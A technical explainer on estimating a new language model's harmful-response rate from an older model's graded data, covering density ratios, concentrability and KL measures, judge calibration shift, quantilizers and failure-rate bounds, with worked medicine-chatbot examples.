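# Estimating a model's safety from another model's data: overlap measures, error bounds and their limits

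## Judging one model by another model's data

Off-policy evaluation uses data from one decision-making system to estimate how another would perform. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. Researchers developed it for cases where testing the new system would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Developers of language models face the same problem when they want to know how safe a new model is but most of their evidence comes from an older one.

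Suppose a developer has released a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Human graders have read 10,000 of its responses and marked 130 (1.3%) as harmful. The developer has now trained a successor and wants to know its rate of harmful responses before release, but the graders have read none of its responses. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) study nearly this case in *OTROPE*. Their evaluator has a small set of human-labelled responses from an earlier model, a larger set of unlabelled responses from the newer one, and prompts from a common source. They observe that human labels tend to lag behind the models, since annotators have typically graded the earlier ones.

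Grading more of last year's responses would not help much. With 10,000 grades, the standard error on the 1.3% rate is about 0.11 percentage points, so the developer already knows the old rate well. More grades would not change the difference between the old rate and the new one, which is still unknown.

### The failure rate and its ingredients

For evaluation, a language model is a policy, meaning a rule that assigns to every context x a probability distribution over responses y. The context is everything the model receives before it answers, whether that is one question or a long conversation with files and search results. The target model π is the model whose safety is in question. The reference model μ is the model that produced the data, known in the off-policy literature as the behaviour policy or logging policy. A harm label h(x, y) is a number from 0 to 1 for how harmful response y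 is in context x, where 0 is a harmless answer and 1 is a clear failure.

The failure rate V is the average harm label over the contexts a model meets and the responses it gives:

V(π) = Σₓ ρ(x) Σᵧ π(y | x) h(x, y)

Here ρ(x) is the probability that context x comes up when people use the target. The inner sum is the target's failure rate in one context, and the outer sum averages it over contexts. Research on off-policy evaluation usually considers a reward to maximise rather than a harm to keep low, but the mathematics is the same. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard statement of the task, which is to estimate the value of a target policy using only historical data from other policies.

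The failure rate V depends on both the model and the population of contexts. The same chatbot could fail once in 10,000 ordinary conversations and once in five when users try to trick it, and both rates would be correct. A reported V is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator says where the contexts came from.

An evaluator with full access and unlimited money would not need the reference model. They would draw contexts from ρ, let the target respond, have experts grade the responses, and then average the grades. All three factors in the formula would then be correct. Borrowing data means filling in at least one of these factors from the reference model.

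### Borrowed responses

The most direct way to borrow data is to reuse the old responses with their grades. For simplicity, suppose each conversation is a single question and people ask both chatbots the same questions. Last year's model refused 60% of the time, gave general information 30% of the time and gave a specific dose 10% of the time. Refusals did no harm, and graders marked 1% of the general answers and 10% of the specific doses as harmful, which gives the 130 failures in 10,000. The successor refuses 20% of the time, gives general information 40% of the time and gives a specific dose 40% of the time. If each kind of answer is as risky as before, the successor's failure rate is 4.4%, more than three times the old model's 1.3%.

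Here the distribution of responses has shifted from μ to π. The contexts and the labelling have stayed fixed, because a given answer to a given question is as harmful as before, whichever model wrote it. The plain average of the old grades is a good estimate of V(μ), but the evaluator needs V(π). For agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes plain averages over logged runs as severely biased for this reason. Those logs may also come from an unknown mixture of model configurations, in which case the evaluator doesn't know exactly what μ is.

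The developer could still use the old grades by counting the specific doses four times as heavily, to match the successor's habits, and adjusting the other answers in the same way. This works in the example because last year's model gave some answers of every kind. If the successor did something its predecessor never did, the old data would contain no grades for it, and reweighting could not make up for that.

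Logs from ordinary use can also be distorted because users often choose their model. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries generously. The ratings reflect which users chose the model as well as what it wrote. In coding, a hard repository can influence both which assistant a developer chooses and whether the patch works. This is confounding, and it can bias a comparison between two models even when the log contains plenty of outputs from both.

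### Borrowed contexts

A single question does not depend on the model that will answer it. By the fourth turn of a conversation, though, the context contains three earlier replies written by some model. The user has also reacted to those replies, by pressing harder after a refusal or asking for more detail after a helpful answer. The part of the conversation before the response being evaluated is called its prefix.

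An evaluator can take last year's conversations, delete the final reply from each and have the new model write that reply instead. Deployment simulation applies this idea to a model that nobody has used yet. The responses now come from π, and expert graders can label them correctly, but last year's model helped to create the contexts. So the inner sum in the formula is right for every context, but the outer sum uses the wrong weights.

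Suppose the successor fails in 2% of conversations whose earlier replies were cautious and in 8% of those whose earlier replies went into specifics. When the successor itself is deployed, 40% of conversations would be of the second kind, because the successor steers them there, and its failure rate would be 4.4%. Only 10% of last year's conversations are of that kind, so the replay gives an estimate of 2.6%, well below 4.4% even though the successor wrote every response tested.

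Jin and Syrgkanis state the conditions under which replay recovers a model's average value. They split evaluation into generating the outputs, which a simulator can do by running any model on stored contexts, and scoring them, for which they use a small experiment that randomly assigns models to users. They prove that the simulator and the experiment together are enough to recover the average, and that the large usage log only makes the estimates more precise. They assume a single round of generation, with everything that influences the output recorded in the context, and that the contexts in the experiment come from the population over which the evaluator wants to average. If the two populations differ, their method still gives the model's value in each context that the data support, but the average over the intended population needs further assumptions. The populations do differ in most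 multi-turn safety testing, because the evaluator wants to average over conversations that the new model will itself have helped to write.

### Borrowed judges

Expert graders are slow, so evaluators often use a judge, an automatic grader whose verdicts stand in for the true harm labels. A judge may be a language model with a grading prompt, a trained classifier, or a probe that reads a model's internal activations. To calibrate the judge, the evaluator compares its verdicts with expert labels and adjusts its scores until the two agree on average. If all the expert labels are for responses from last year's model, the evaluator is judging the new model with a calibration based on the old one.

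With g(x, y) for the judge's score, the target's failure rate splits exactly into two parts:

V(π) = E_π[g] + E_π[h − g]

The evaluator can measure the first part by running the judge on the target's outputs. The second part is the judge's average error on those outputs, which requires expert labels to compute. A judge calibrated on the reference has E_μ[h − g] = 0, but the evaluator needs the same equation to hold with π in place of μ, a condition called transport. The true labelling rule h is the same for both models, and the contexts may be too, but the target produces a different mix of outputs, so the judge's errors may no longer average to zero.

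Suppose that on 10,000 responses from last year's model, the judge missed 30 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 30 harmless ones. These errors cancelled, so its estimate of the harmful rate was correct, at 1.3%. The successor writes more smoothly, and 440 of its 10,000 responses are harmful. The judge misses half of those and again wrongly flags 30 harmless ones, so its estimate is 2.5% when the true rate is 4.4%. A common correction, prediction-powered inference, adds the judge's average error on labelled data to its average score on unlabelled data. With last year's labels, that correction is zero and the estimate stays at 2.5%. Xiang and colleagues make the general point that when the labelled responses come from another model, the corrected estimate is unbiased only if the judge's average error is the same for both models.

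### Why evaluators borrow

Classical off-policy evaluation assumes that the target policy cannot be run. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning (2022)* makes this assumption in describing the offline setting, where the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot execute a policy. The assumption suits problems such as choosing treatments for patients, where the only way to try a policy is to apply it to someone.

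For language models, the costs are mostly reversed. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that generating text is cheap and reliable labels are expensive. In their benchmark, a label from the grader they treated as ground truth, itself a language model, cost sixteen times as much as a score from the cheap judge. Labels from human experts would cost even more. Rare harms also raise the cost of labeling, because at a failure rate of one in 10,000, graders must read about 100,000 responses to find ten failures.

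An evaluator who can sample from the target generally should. Fresh responses remove the shift from μ to π without reweighting, so the evaluator doesn't need the probabilities that either model assigns to its text, which companies often do not provide. The other two shifts remain. The contexts are still last year's if the prompts are prefixes from last year's conversations, and so is the judge's calibration if it learned from last year's labels. Landesberg and Narayan write of the judge, "The calibration is always off-policy; the actions may or may not be." This is true as long as the expert labels come only from the reference. They propose having experts grade a small sample of the target's outputs to check whether the judge's average error there is zero, which requires some of the labels that the evaluator had hoped to avoid.

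Realistic contexts are scarce before release, and more spending does not fix this. Nobody outside the developer has yet used the new model in ordinary conversation, so no sample from its own ρ exists. Developers can write test conversations or have another model play the user, but the only real traffic available comes from earlier models.

The remaining constraint is access, since an outside evaluator may get a few days with a model before release, or none, and may then have to reason from its predecessor. Testing agents is close to the classical case, because a trial run can send real emails or delete real files. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* therefore trains a model of the environment on logged runs, aiming to estimate an agent's performance without running the agent in the real environment.

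### Where concentrability came from

The standard measure of how well data from one policy can be used to judge another is the concentrability coefficient. It comes from the analysis of approximate dynamic programming, a family of methods that compute the long-run value of each state of a system by repeated, imperfect updates. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, noticed that existing guarantees depended on the largest error at any state, while fitting methods such as linear regression keep an average squared error small. That average can be small even when errors are large at states the data seldom reach, so a guarantee needs a factor that relates the average error on the data to the error at those states. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, restate his factor as the largest ratio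 between the probability of moving to a state and the probability of that state in the data. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, replaced this with a weaker condition on where the system can be after m steps, and called the ratio at each step its concentrability. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, applied a simplified version to offline reinforcement learning, where the data are fixed in advance. They required one constant C to bound the ratio for every distribution over states and actions that any policy could produce. In work on the post-training of language models, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, treat the prompt as the context and the entire response as a single action, and take the largest ratio between a policy's probability of a response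 and the reference model's. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use the same ratio to explain why some pre-trained models improve more than others in later training.

Nearly all of this work is about whether a learner can find a good policy. The learner does not know beforehand where that policy will lead, so the older coefficients range over every policy, and Santos and colleagues find them hard to interpret for this reason. An evaluator has only one target and one reference, so the coefficient requires only the largest value of π(y | x)/μ(y | x). For the medicine chatbots, that value is 4, the ratio for answers that name a dose.

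## How overlap between two models is measured

In the medicine example, the largest ratio between the two models was 4. Dangerous answers are usually rarer than in that example, and the ratios for rare answers can be much larger. Suppose people repeatedly ask whether they can take two particular drugs together, and there are only three kinds of response. Most responses are safe, some give a wrong dose (harm A), and some falsely assure the user that the drugs do not interact (harm B). Both harms count as full failures, with a harm label of 1.

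| Response | Reference μ | Target π | Ratio π/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.986 |
| Harm A | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Harm B | 0.001 | 0.020 | 20 |
| Failure rate V | 0.011 | 0.025 | |

The target model gives wrong doses half as often as the reference model, but it gives false assurances 20 times as often. False assurances make up 80% of the target's failures and 9% of the reference's. An evaluator who graded 1,000 responses from the reference would expect to find one false assurance.

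### The density ratio and its maximum

The density ratio, or weight, of a response is the target's probability of giving it divided by the reference's:

w(x, y) = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

If the reference can produce every response that the target can, the average ratio over the reference's responses is exactly 1, because multiplying each ratio by μ gives π, whose probabilities sum to 1. Ratios slightly below 1 on common responses therefore offset large ratios on rare ones, as in the table.

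The concentrability coefficient, written C∞, is the largest of these ratios, which is 20 here. Santos and colleagues give the usual convention for zeros, which makes the coefficient infinite if the target can produce even one response that the reference never produces, however rare or harmless that response is.

C∞ does not measure how often the target gives the response with the largest ratio. If both models gave harm B a hundred times less often, C∞ would still be 20, even though harm B would make up only two in 10,000 of the target's responses. The calculation also does not use the harm labels, so C∞ would be the same if harm B were a harmless response.

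The ratios also depend on which model supplies the data. If the evaluator had data from the new model and wanted to judge the old one, the largest ratio would be 2, for harm A. Data from the new model would be a fairly good basis for judging the old one, but not the other way around.

The ratios in the table are for kinds of response, but a language model assigns probabilities to exact texts. It writes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the ratio for the text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the target is 5% more likely than the reference to choose each token of a 200-token answer, the ratio for the whole answer is about 17,000. Jiang and Xie (2025) state in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that if no single step has a ratio above C, a sequence of H steps can have a ratio of up to C^H. Grouping texts into kinds can lower the maximum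 ratio but not raise it, because a group's ratio is an average of its members' ratios. Two models could therefore overlap well in the kinds of advice they give but very poorly in the exact wording.

### Averages of the ratio

The second-moment coefficient C2 is the average squared density ratio under the reference. Since μ·w² equals π·w, it is also the average ratio under the target:

C2 = E_μ[w²] = E_π[w] = 1 + χ²(π‖μ)

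The last term is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (w − 1)² under the reference. In the example, safe responses contribute 0.961 to C2, harm A contributes 0.0025 and harm B contributes 0.400, for a total of 1.36. So a response raises C2 a lot only if its ratio is large and the target produces it fairly often.

Published values of this coefficient are easy to misread because papers scale it differently. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses C2 itself, under the name L1 coverage coefficient, and includes a factor of one half in the chi-squared divergence, so C2 equals one plus twice the divergence. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) uses an L2 version, the square root of the average squared ratio. The same overlap in the three-outcome example can therefore be reported as a coefficient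 of 1.36, a square root of 1.17, or a chi-squared divergence of 0.36 without the factor of one half and 0.18 with it.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio under the target:

KL(π‖μ) = E_π[log w]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the example, Harm B contributes 0.060 nats and the other two responses together contribute −0.017, for a total of 0.043. KL is the measure developers are most likely to already have, because common training methods for language models subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the new model close to its starting point.

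KL is a poor guide to the largest ratios. The table below compares the example with two variations. In one, the reference produces harm B only once in a million responses, and the probability removed from harm B goes to safe responses. In the other, the models differ only in layout, since the reference formats half of its answers as lists and the target formats 80% of its answers that way. The last column is the share of the target's responses with a ratio of at least 10.

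| Pair of models | C∞ | C2 | KL (nats) | Share with ratio ≥ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-outcome example | 20 | 1.36 | 0.043 | 0.02 |
| Reference gives harm B once in a million | 20,000 | 401 | 0.180 | 0.02 |
| Different layout only | 1.6 | 1.36 | 0.193 | 0 |

Making harm B a thousand times rarer in the reference multiplies its ratio by a thousand but adds only 6.9 to the ratio's logarithm. Since harm B makes up 2% of the target's responses, KL rises by just 0.14 nats. The change in layout has a larger KL than either of the other pairs, although none of its responses has a ratio above 1.6. An evaluator who ranked the three pairs by KL would therefore trust the old data least for the change in layout, where the two models overlap best. C2 clearly separates the once-in-a-million case from the original example, but it has the same value for the change in layout as for the original example,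 because many modest ratios can add up to as much as one large ratio on a rare response.

A KL penalty during training does not rule out large ratios either. Huang, Zhan and colleagues compare the optimal policies under different penalties. With a reward between 0 and R and a penalty of strength β, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can have ratios as large as exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same strength limits them to 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and, ignoring the constant factor, 11. A target trained from the reference under a KL penalty could therefore give some responses thousands of times as often as the reference does.

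### How the measures are ordered

The three coefficients always come in the same order once KL is on the same scale as the others:

1 ≤ exp(KL) ≤ C2 ≤ C∞

For the three-outcome example, the values are 1, 1.04, 1.36 and 20. KL is the average of a logarithm, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, so KL is at most log C2. C2 is the average ratio under the target, so it cannot exceed the maximum ratio. Jiang and Xie use this last inequality to show that the variance of importance weights grows in proportion to the largest weight rather than to its square.

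Because of this order, a small C∞ guarantees that C2 and KL are also small. The reverse does not hold without more information. KL can be tiny while C2 is enormous if the target gives the responses with huge ratios rarely enough. But if the evaluator also knows a finite upper limit on the ratio, KL limits the chi-squared divergence. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses an inequality of this kind, which multiplies KL by a factor that grows with C∞. For C∞ = 20, the factor is about 8.8, so a KL of 0.043 nats allows a chi-squared divergence of at most 0.375, close to the true value of 0.364. However, the evaluator must know C∞ to choose the factor, and C∞ is the hardest of these quantities to find out.

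### The coverage profile

A single average cannot show whether a difference comes from many modest ratios or a few extreme ones. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the tail of the distribution directly. Their coverage profile is the probability, over contexts and the target's responses, that the ratio reaches a threshold N:

Cov_N(π‖μ) = P_π[w ≥ N]

The profile describes the distribution of the log ratio, whereas KL is only its mean. In the three-outcome example, the profile at N = 10 is 0.02. It is also 0.02 in a variation where the reference produces harm B once in a million responses, so the value at N = 10 does not distinguish the two cases. At N = 100, the profile is 0 in the original example and 0.02 in the variation.

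The threshold N comes from Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. If the target gives a response at least N times as often as the reference does, N draws from the reference are likely to be too few to match the target. Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. They also trained models on a graph-reasoning task and tracked both measures during training. KL improved steadily, but the profile sometimes got worse, and for large N the profile better predicted whether one of N attempts would succeed. The final KL grew in proportion to sequence length, while the profile did not change.

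*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern in training. After reinforcement learning, a model that had first learned the correct derivation of a problem reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified model stalled near 10% because it rarely produced the full chain of reasoning. These experiments are about learning good behaviour, so they support the profile as a measure of what a model's samples will contain, but they do not test whether it predicts errors in a safety estimate.

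KL does put an upper limit on the profile. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any N of at least e (about 2.72),

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

For the example, this gives an upper limit of 0.033 at N = 10, where the true value is 0.02, and 0.0213 at N = 20, which is almost exact. However, the limit falls slowly as N grows because the denominator is a logarithm. With a KL of 0.5 nats, which is easy to reach over a long response, it still allows about 4% of the target's responses to have ratios above a million.

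The two measures also differ when the target sometimes gives an answer that the reference never gives. If the target gives it once in 10,000 responses, C∞, C2 and KL are all infinite, but the profile at any N above 1 can be as low as 0.0001, the probability of that answer. The profile gives an evaluator a more useful description of the problem, although once in 10,000 may still be too often if the answer is dangerous.

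### Averages and worst cases over contexts

The example so far has involved only one question. With many contexts, an evaluator can calculate each measure for each context and report the average or the worst value. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines both C2 and C∞ for a single prompt, because the researchers study how to choose the best response to a given request. They note that C∞ for a prompt can be exponentially large while its C2 stays close to a constant.

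The choice between the average and the worst value matters when the models differ only in unusual contexts. Suppose they behave identically in 99% of conversations, and in the other 1% the user attempts a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The reference complies with 0.1% of these attempts and the target with half of them. In the jailbreak conversations, C2 is about 250 and the largest ratio is 500. Averaged over all conversations, C2 is only 3.5 and KL is 0.028 nats, lower than in the three-outcome example. A developer who saw only the average KL could conclude that the models were nearly the same.

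An average over contexts also depends on how common each kind of context is. If jailbreak attempts made up 10% of conversations, the average C2 would be about 26, even though neither model had changed. If the recorded conversations also come from a different population, the ratio for a context and response together is the product of two ratios, one for how common the context is and one for how likely the response is in that context. If jailbreak attempts made up 1% of the recorded conversations and 10% of the target's, the largest combined ratio would be 10 × 500, or 5,000. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates a chi-squared coefficient into a prompt shift and a policy shift for this reason. The separation is useful because new prompts can correct the mix of contexts but can't make up for responses that the reference rarely gives.

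### One target or every candidate

Single-policy concentrability means that a coefficient such as C∞ or C2 is finite, and preferably small, for one policy of interest. All-policy concentrability requires this of every policy in a set of candidates. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) compare the two conditions for the problem of learning a good policy in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*. Older algorithms need data that cover every candidate, while newer ones need data that cover only a good policy.

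In the three-outcome example, C∞ is 20 for the actual target but 1,000 if the candidates include every possible policy. One of those policies always gives harm B, which the reference gives with probability 0.001, so its ratio is 1/0.001. For a set that broad, the coefficient is one divided by the probability of the reference's least likely response. Jiang and Xie observe that if the evaluator knows nothing about the target in advance, the best reference chooses uniformly at random, and the coefficient then equals the number of possible actions. That would be 3 in the example, but for a language model it would be the number of possible texts. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, makes a similar point with the game of Go, where almost any board position can be reached by some policy.

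Song and colleagues use an intermediate condition that requires the reference to cover only the policies within a certain KL divergence of it. They warn that the resulting coefficient can still be large, as the comparison of KL and C∞ above would suggest.

The single-policy condition is not enough when an evaluator uses the same old data to compare many versions of a model and pick the one that looks safest. A version whose typical responses are rare in the data will have an unreliable estimate, so it may look safest by chance. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) explains that learning algorithms typically need all-policy coverage when they have no built-in protection against such overestimation. Algorithms with this protection penalize policies that the data cover poorly, and can then perform as well as any policy that the data cover well.

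*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) constructs a problem with three possible responses in which the data cover the best response well and a bad response only barely. By chance, a human comparison can favour the bad response. Several standard training methods then put too much weight on it, and the resulting policy loses more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least about 10%.

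In their setting, the data may come from models other than the one where training starts. This matters for evaluators too, because a developer may know that the target has stayed close to its own starting model, but if a different model produced the graded responses, the developer cannot infer C∞ or C2 for those data from that closeness.

### Overlap relative to a class of errors

C∞ allows for any possible pattern of harm. It counts the ratio for harm B in full even if the evaluator could work out how harmful those responses are from similar ones. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define a weaker coefficient that depends on the functions the evaluator is willing to consider. Their definition covers tasks with many steps. For a single response, it reduces to a comparison of squared prediction errors:

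C_F = max over f in F of E_π[(f − h)²] / E_μ[(f − h)²]

Here F is a set of possible scoring functions, and f(x, y) is the harm that one of them predicts. The coefficient is the largest factor by which the average squared error can grow when the evaluator moves from the reference's responses to the target's. If F contains every function, it includes one that is wrong only on harm B, so the coefficient is 20, the same as C∞. For any smaller set, it is at most C∞. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves this inequality for a closely related coefficient, and *OPRIDE* (2026) still uses Xie and colleagues' version to learn from human preferences.

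Suppose every function in F gives one score to safe responses and another to all harmful ones, whether A or B. Harmful responses make up 2.5% of the target's output and 1.1% of the reference's, so C_F is 0.025/0.011, or about 2.3. If the reference never gave harm B and gave harm A in 1.1% of its responses, C∞ would be infinite, but C_F would still be about 2.3. The evaluator could learn the size of the error on harm B from harm A, because the assumption about F makes the two errors equal.

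That assumption could be wrong, because a judge might recognise a wrong dose but miss a false assurance about an interaction. If F includes a function that is correct on safe responses and harm A but wrong on harm B, the numerator is 0.02 and the denominator is zero, so C_F is also infinite. A restricted class can replace overlap only to the extent that the evaluator knows how the judge's errors on familiar responses relate to its errors on unfamiliar ones. Xie and colleagues make the same point more generally, explaining that two very different distributions can still allow reasonable transfer if the functions cannot distinguish them.

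Linear functions are the standard case between these extremes. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) describes each response by d numerical features and assumes its reward is a weighted sum of them. The reference then needs to produce responses that vary in every direction of the feature space, but not every possible response. With a well-chosen reference, the paper's squared coefficient grows in proportion to d, regardless of how many responses are possible.

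Linear prediction can still amplify errors. Suppose a single feature is 1 for harm A, 3 for harm B and 0 for safe responses. Any error on harm B is then three times the error on harm A. If the reference gives harm A in 1.1% of its responses and never gives harm B, C_F is finite but rises to about 17.

### What an evaluator can calculate

An evaluator who has both models' log-probabilities for a response can calculate its exact density ratio by subtracting the reference's log-probability from the target's and taking the exponential. If the responses come from the target, the average log ratio estimates KL, the average ratio estimates C2, and the share of ratios above N estimates the coverage profile. Chen and colleagues stress that neither KL nor the coverage profile can be estimated in general if one of the two probabilities is unknown, as is normal when the data come from human writers.

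The largest ratio in a sample is only a lower limit on the maximum, C∞, and the true value could be much higher, because log-probabilities are available only for responses that someone has sampled or thought to check. In the three-outcome example, 100 responses from the target have a 13% chance of containing no case of harm B. The largest observed ratio would then be 0.986, and the estimated KL would be slightly negative, although the true KL cannot be negative. With 100 responses from the reference, the chance of missing harm B is 90%.

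An evaluator who controls data collection can guarantee a finite C∞. If the target itself produces 5% of the recorded responses and the older model produces the rest, the probability of any response in the combined data is at least a twentieth of its probability under the target, so no ratio can exceed 20. But this requires running the target and having experts grade its responses.

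## What a bounded ratio guarantees about a safety score

In the three-outcome example, no response is more than 20 times as likely under the target as under the reference. Everything this fact implies about the target's failure rate follows from one identity. Multiplying μ by the density ratio w gives π, so

V(π) = Σₓ ρ(x) Σᵧ μ(y | x) w(x, y) h(x, y) = E_μ[w·h]

The target's failure rate is therefore the average, over the reference's responses, of each harm label multiplied by that response's ratio. In the example, harm A contributes 0.010 × 0.5 = 0.005 and harm B contributes 0.001 × 20 = 0.020, which add up to the true rate of 0.025. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to estimate an untested model's risk from a trusted model's data.

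### The assumptions

The identity requires the same contexts and the same grading for both models. To use it, an evaluator also needs a fixed target and some knowledge of the ratios.

- Same contexts: people bring the same questions to both models, in the same proportions.
- Same harm label for the same text: a given response in a given context is equally harmful whichever model wrote it, and graders would mark it the same way.
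- Fixed target: the evaluator settled on the target before looking at the graded data.
- Known ratio: to reweight the data, the evaluator needs w for every graded response that has a harm label above zero. For a ceiling on the failure rate, a finite upper limit on w is enough.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show where the assumptions about contexts and labels enter. They retrain a reward model, which scores responses according to human preferences, so that it stays accurate as the language model changes. Their data are pairs of responses from the old model, each labelled with the response a person preferred. They weight each pair by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Both probabilities include the chance of the prompt and the chance that a person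 would have that preference, but these factors cancel, leaving only the probabilities that the models assign to the responses. The factors would not cancel if the new model received different prompts or if people's preferences had changed, and neither change could be detected from the models' probabilities.

### A ceiling on the target's failure rate

Harm labels are never negative, so replacing every ratio in the identity with the largest one can only raise the total:

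V(π) = E_μ[w·h] ≤ C∞ · E_μ[h] = C∞ · V(μ)

In the example, the ceiling is 20 × 0.011 = 0.22, almost nine times the true rate of 0.025. It is so high because the factor of 20 is applied to all of the reference's failures, and most of them are wrong doses, which the target gives half as often as the reference. But an evaluator who knows only C∞ and V(μ) cannot lower the ceiling, because a model that gave wrong doses in 20% of its responses and false assurances in 2% would have the same C∞ and a failure rate of 0.22.

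The ceiling is much closer to the true rate when the responses with the largest ratio also cause most of the harm. For the two medicine chatbots, C∞ was 4 and the old model's failure rate was 1.3%, so the ceiling was 5.2%, while the new model's true rate was 4.4%. Responses that gave specific doses had the ratio of 4 and accounted for 100 of the old model's 130 failures.

Ratios on harmless responses don't affect V, because their labels are zero. But they can affect C∞, which is very large if the target readily writes limericks and the reference almost never does. An evaluator who knows that the limericks are harmless can ignore them and use the largest ratio among harmful responses instead of C∞.

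The ceiling also applies when graders have found no failures. Suppose they read 10,000 independent responses from the reference and mark none as harmful. If the reference's true failure rate were 0.03%, they would have a 5% chance of finding no failures, so 0.03% is a 95% upper confidence limit on V(μ). With C∞ = 20, the corresponding limit on V(π) is 0.6%. Lowering that limit to 0.03% would require about 200,000 reference responses with no failures, or 10,000 from the target itself. If the target can fail in a way that the reference never does, C∞ is infinite, and no number of clean reference responses gives a ceiling on V(π).

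### Systems built to respect a ratio limit

An evaluator usually has to work out C∞ for a target that someone else trained, but a designer can choose C∞ in advance and build the system to stay within it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this in her work on quantilizers, presented at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. Many theories of AI assume a maximiser, an agent that takes the action with the highest expected utility. If the designers left something they care about out of the utility function, that action may be a disaster. MIRI's example is a system told to make money on the stock market that has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

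A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. Suppose a human trader would choose among 1,000 strategies with equal probability, and one of them crashes the market. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses among the best 100, so the probability of choosing each of these rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the crash strategy scores highest, a maximiser would always choose it, but the quantilizer would choose it with probability 1 in 100.

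A quantilizer's density ratio relative to the base distribution is at most 1/q. Taylor's theorem follows from the ceiling on harm, with the base distribution as the reference and 1/q as C∞. For any cost that is never negative, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The bound holds even if the designers don't know what the cost is or which actions incur it. The post *when to use quantilization* describes the original setting as having a hidden loss, which could be any function that never adds to utility.

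Quantilizers are also optimal among strategies with this guarantee. A strategy can guarantee at most 10 times the base cost, for every possible cost, only if it keeps every ratio at or below 10. If it chose one action 12 times as often as the base distribution does, a cost that fell only on that action would be 12 times as high. A quantilizer gets the most utility possible within this limit because it raises the probabilities of the best actions as far as the limit permits.

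The guarantee is relative, so if the base distribution causes harm 1% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer could cause harm up to 10% of the time. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution and that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Two successive choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, so if the harm comes from the combination, the bound on harm after two choices is 100 times the base level.

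Prinster and colleagues impose a ratio limit on a model after training. The user sets a tolerable failure rate, and the method uses data from the trusted model to choose the limit. When the system runs, it discards some of the new model's outputs so that the rest stay within the limit. In the three-outcome example, a limit of 5 would reduce harm B from 2% to at most 0.5% of responses. If safe responses replaced the harmful ones removed, the target's failure rate would fall from 2.5% to 1.0%, slightly below the reference's.

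### The error in the raw score

An evaluator who does not reweight the data reports the reference's failure rate as an estimate of the target's. The error in this raw score is

V(π) − V(μ) = Σₓ ρ(x) Σᵧ [π(y | x) − μ(y | x)] h(x, y)

Since labels lie between 0 and 1, this difference is largest when every response that the target gives more often is fully harmful and every other response is harmless. It then equals the total variation distance, the probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance also bounds the error in the other direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this relationship to bound how much a bounded reward can change when training changes a model.

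In the example, only harm B is more common under the target, so the total variation distance is 0.020 − 0.001 = 0.019. The actual error is 0.014, because the target's lower rate of harm A offsets part of the increase. An evaluator who knew the distance could therefore conclude that V(π) is at most 0.030, close to the true 0.025.

However, C∞ gives only a very weak limit on total variation. Wherever π is larger than μ, μ is still at least π/C∞, so the difference π − μ is at most (1 − 1/C∞)π. Adding up these differences over all responses gives

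|V(π) − V(μ)| ≤ TV(π, μ) ≤ 1 − 1/C∞

For C∞ = 20, the limit is 0.95, which rules out almost nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. Two models can differ by this much. For example, if the reference model gives one harmful answer 5% of the time and the target model always gives it, the largest ratio is 20. The raw score is then 0.05, while the true rate is 1.

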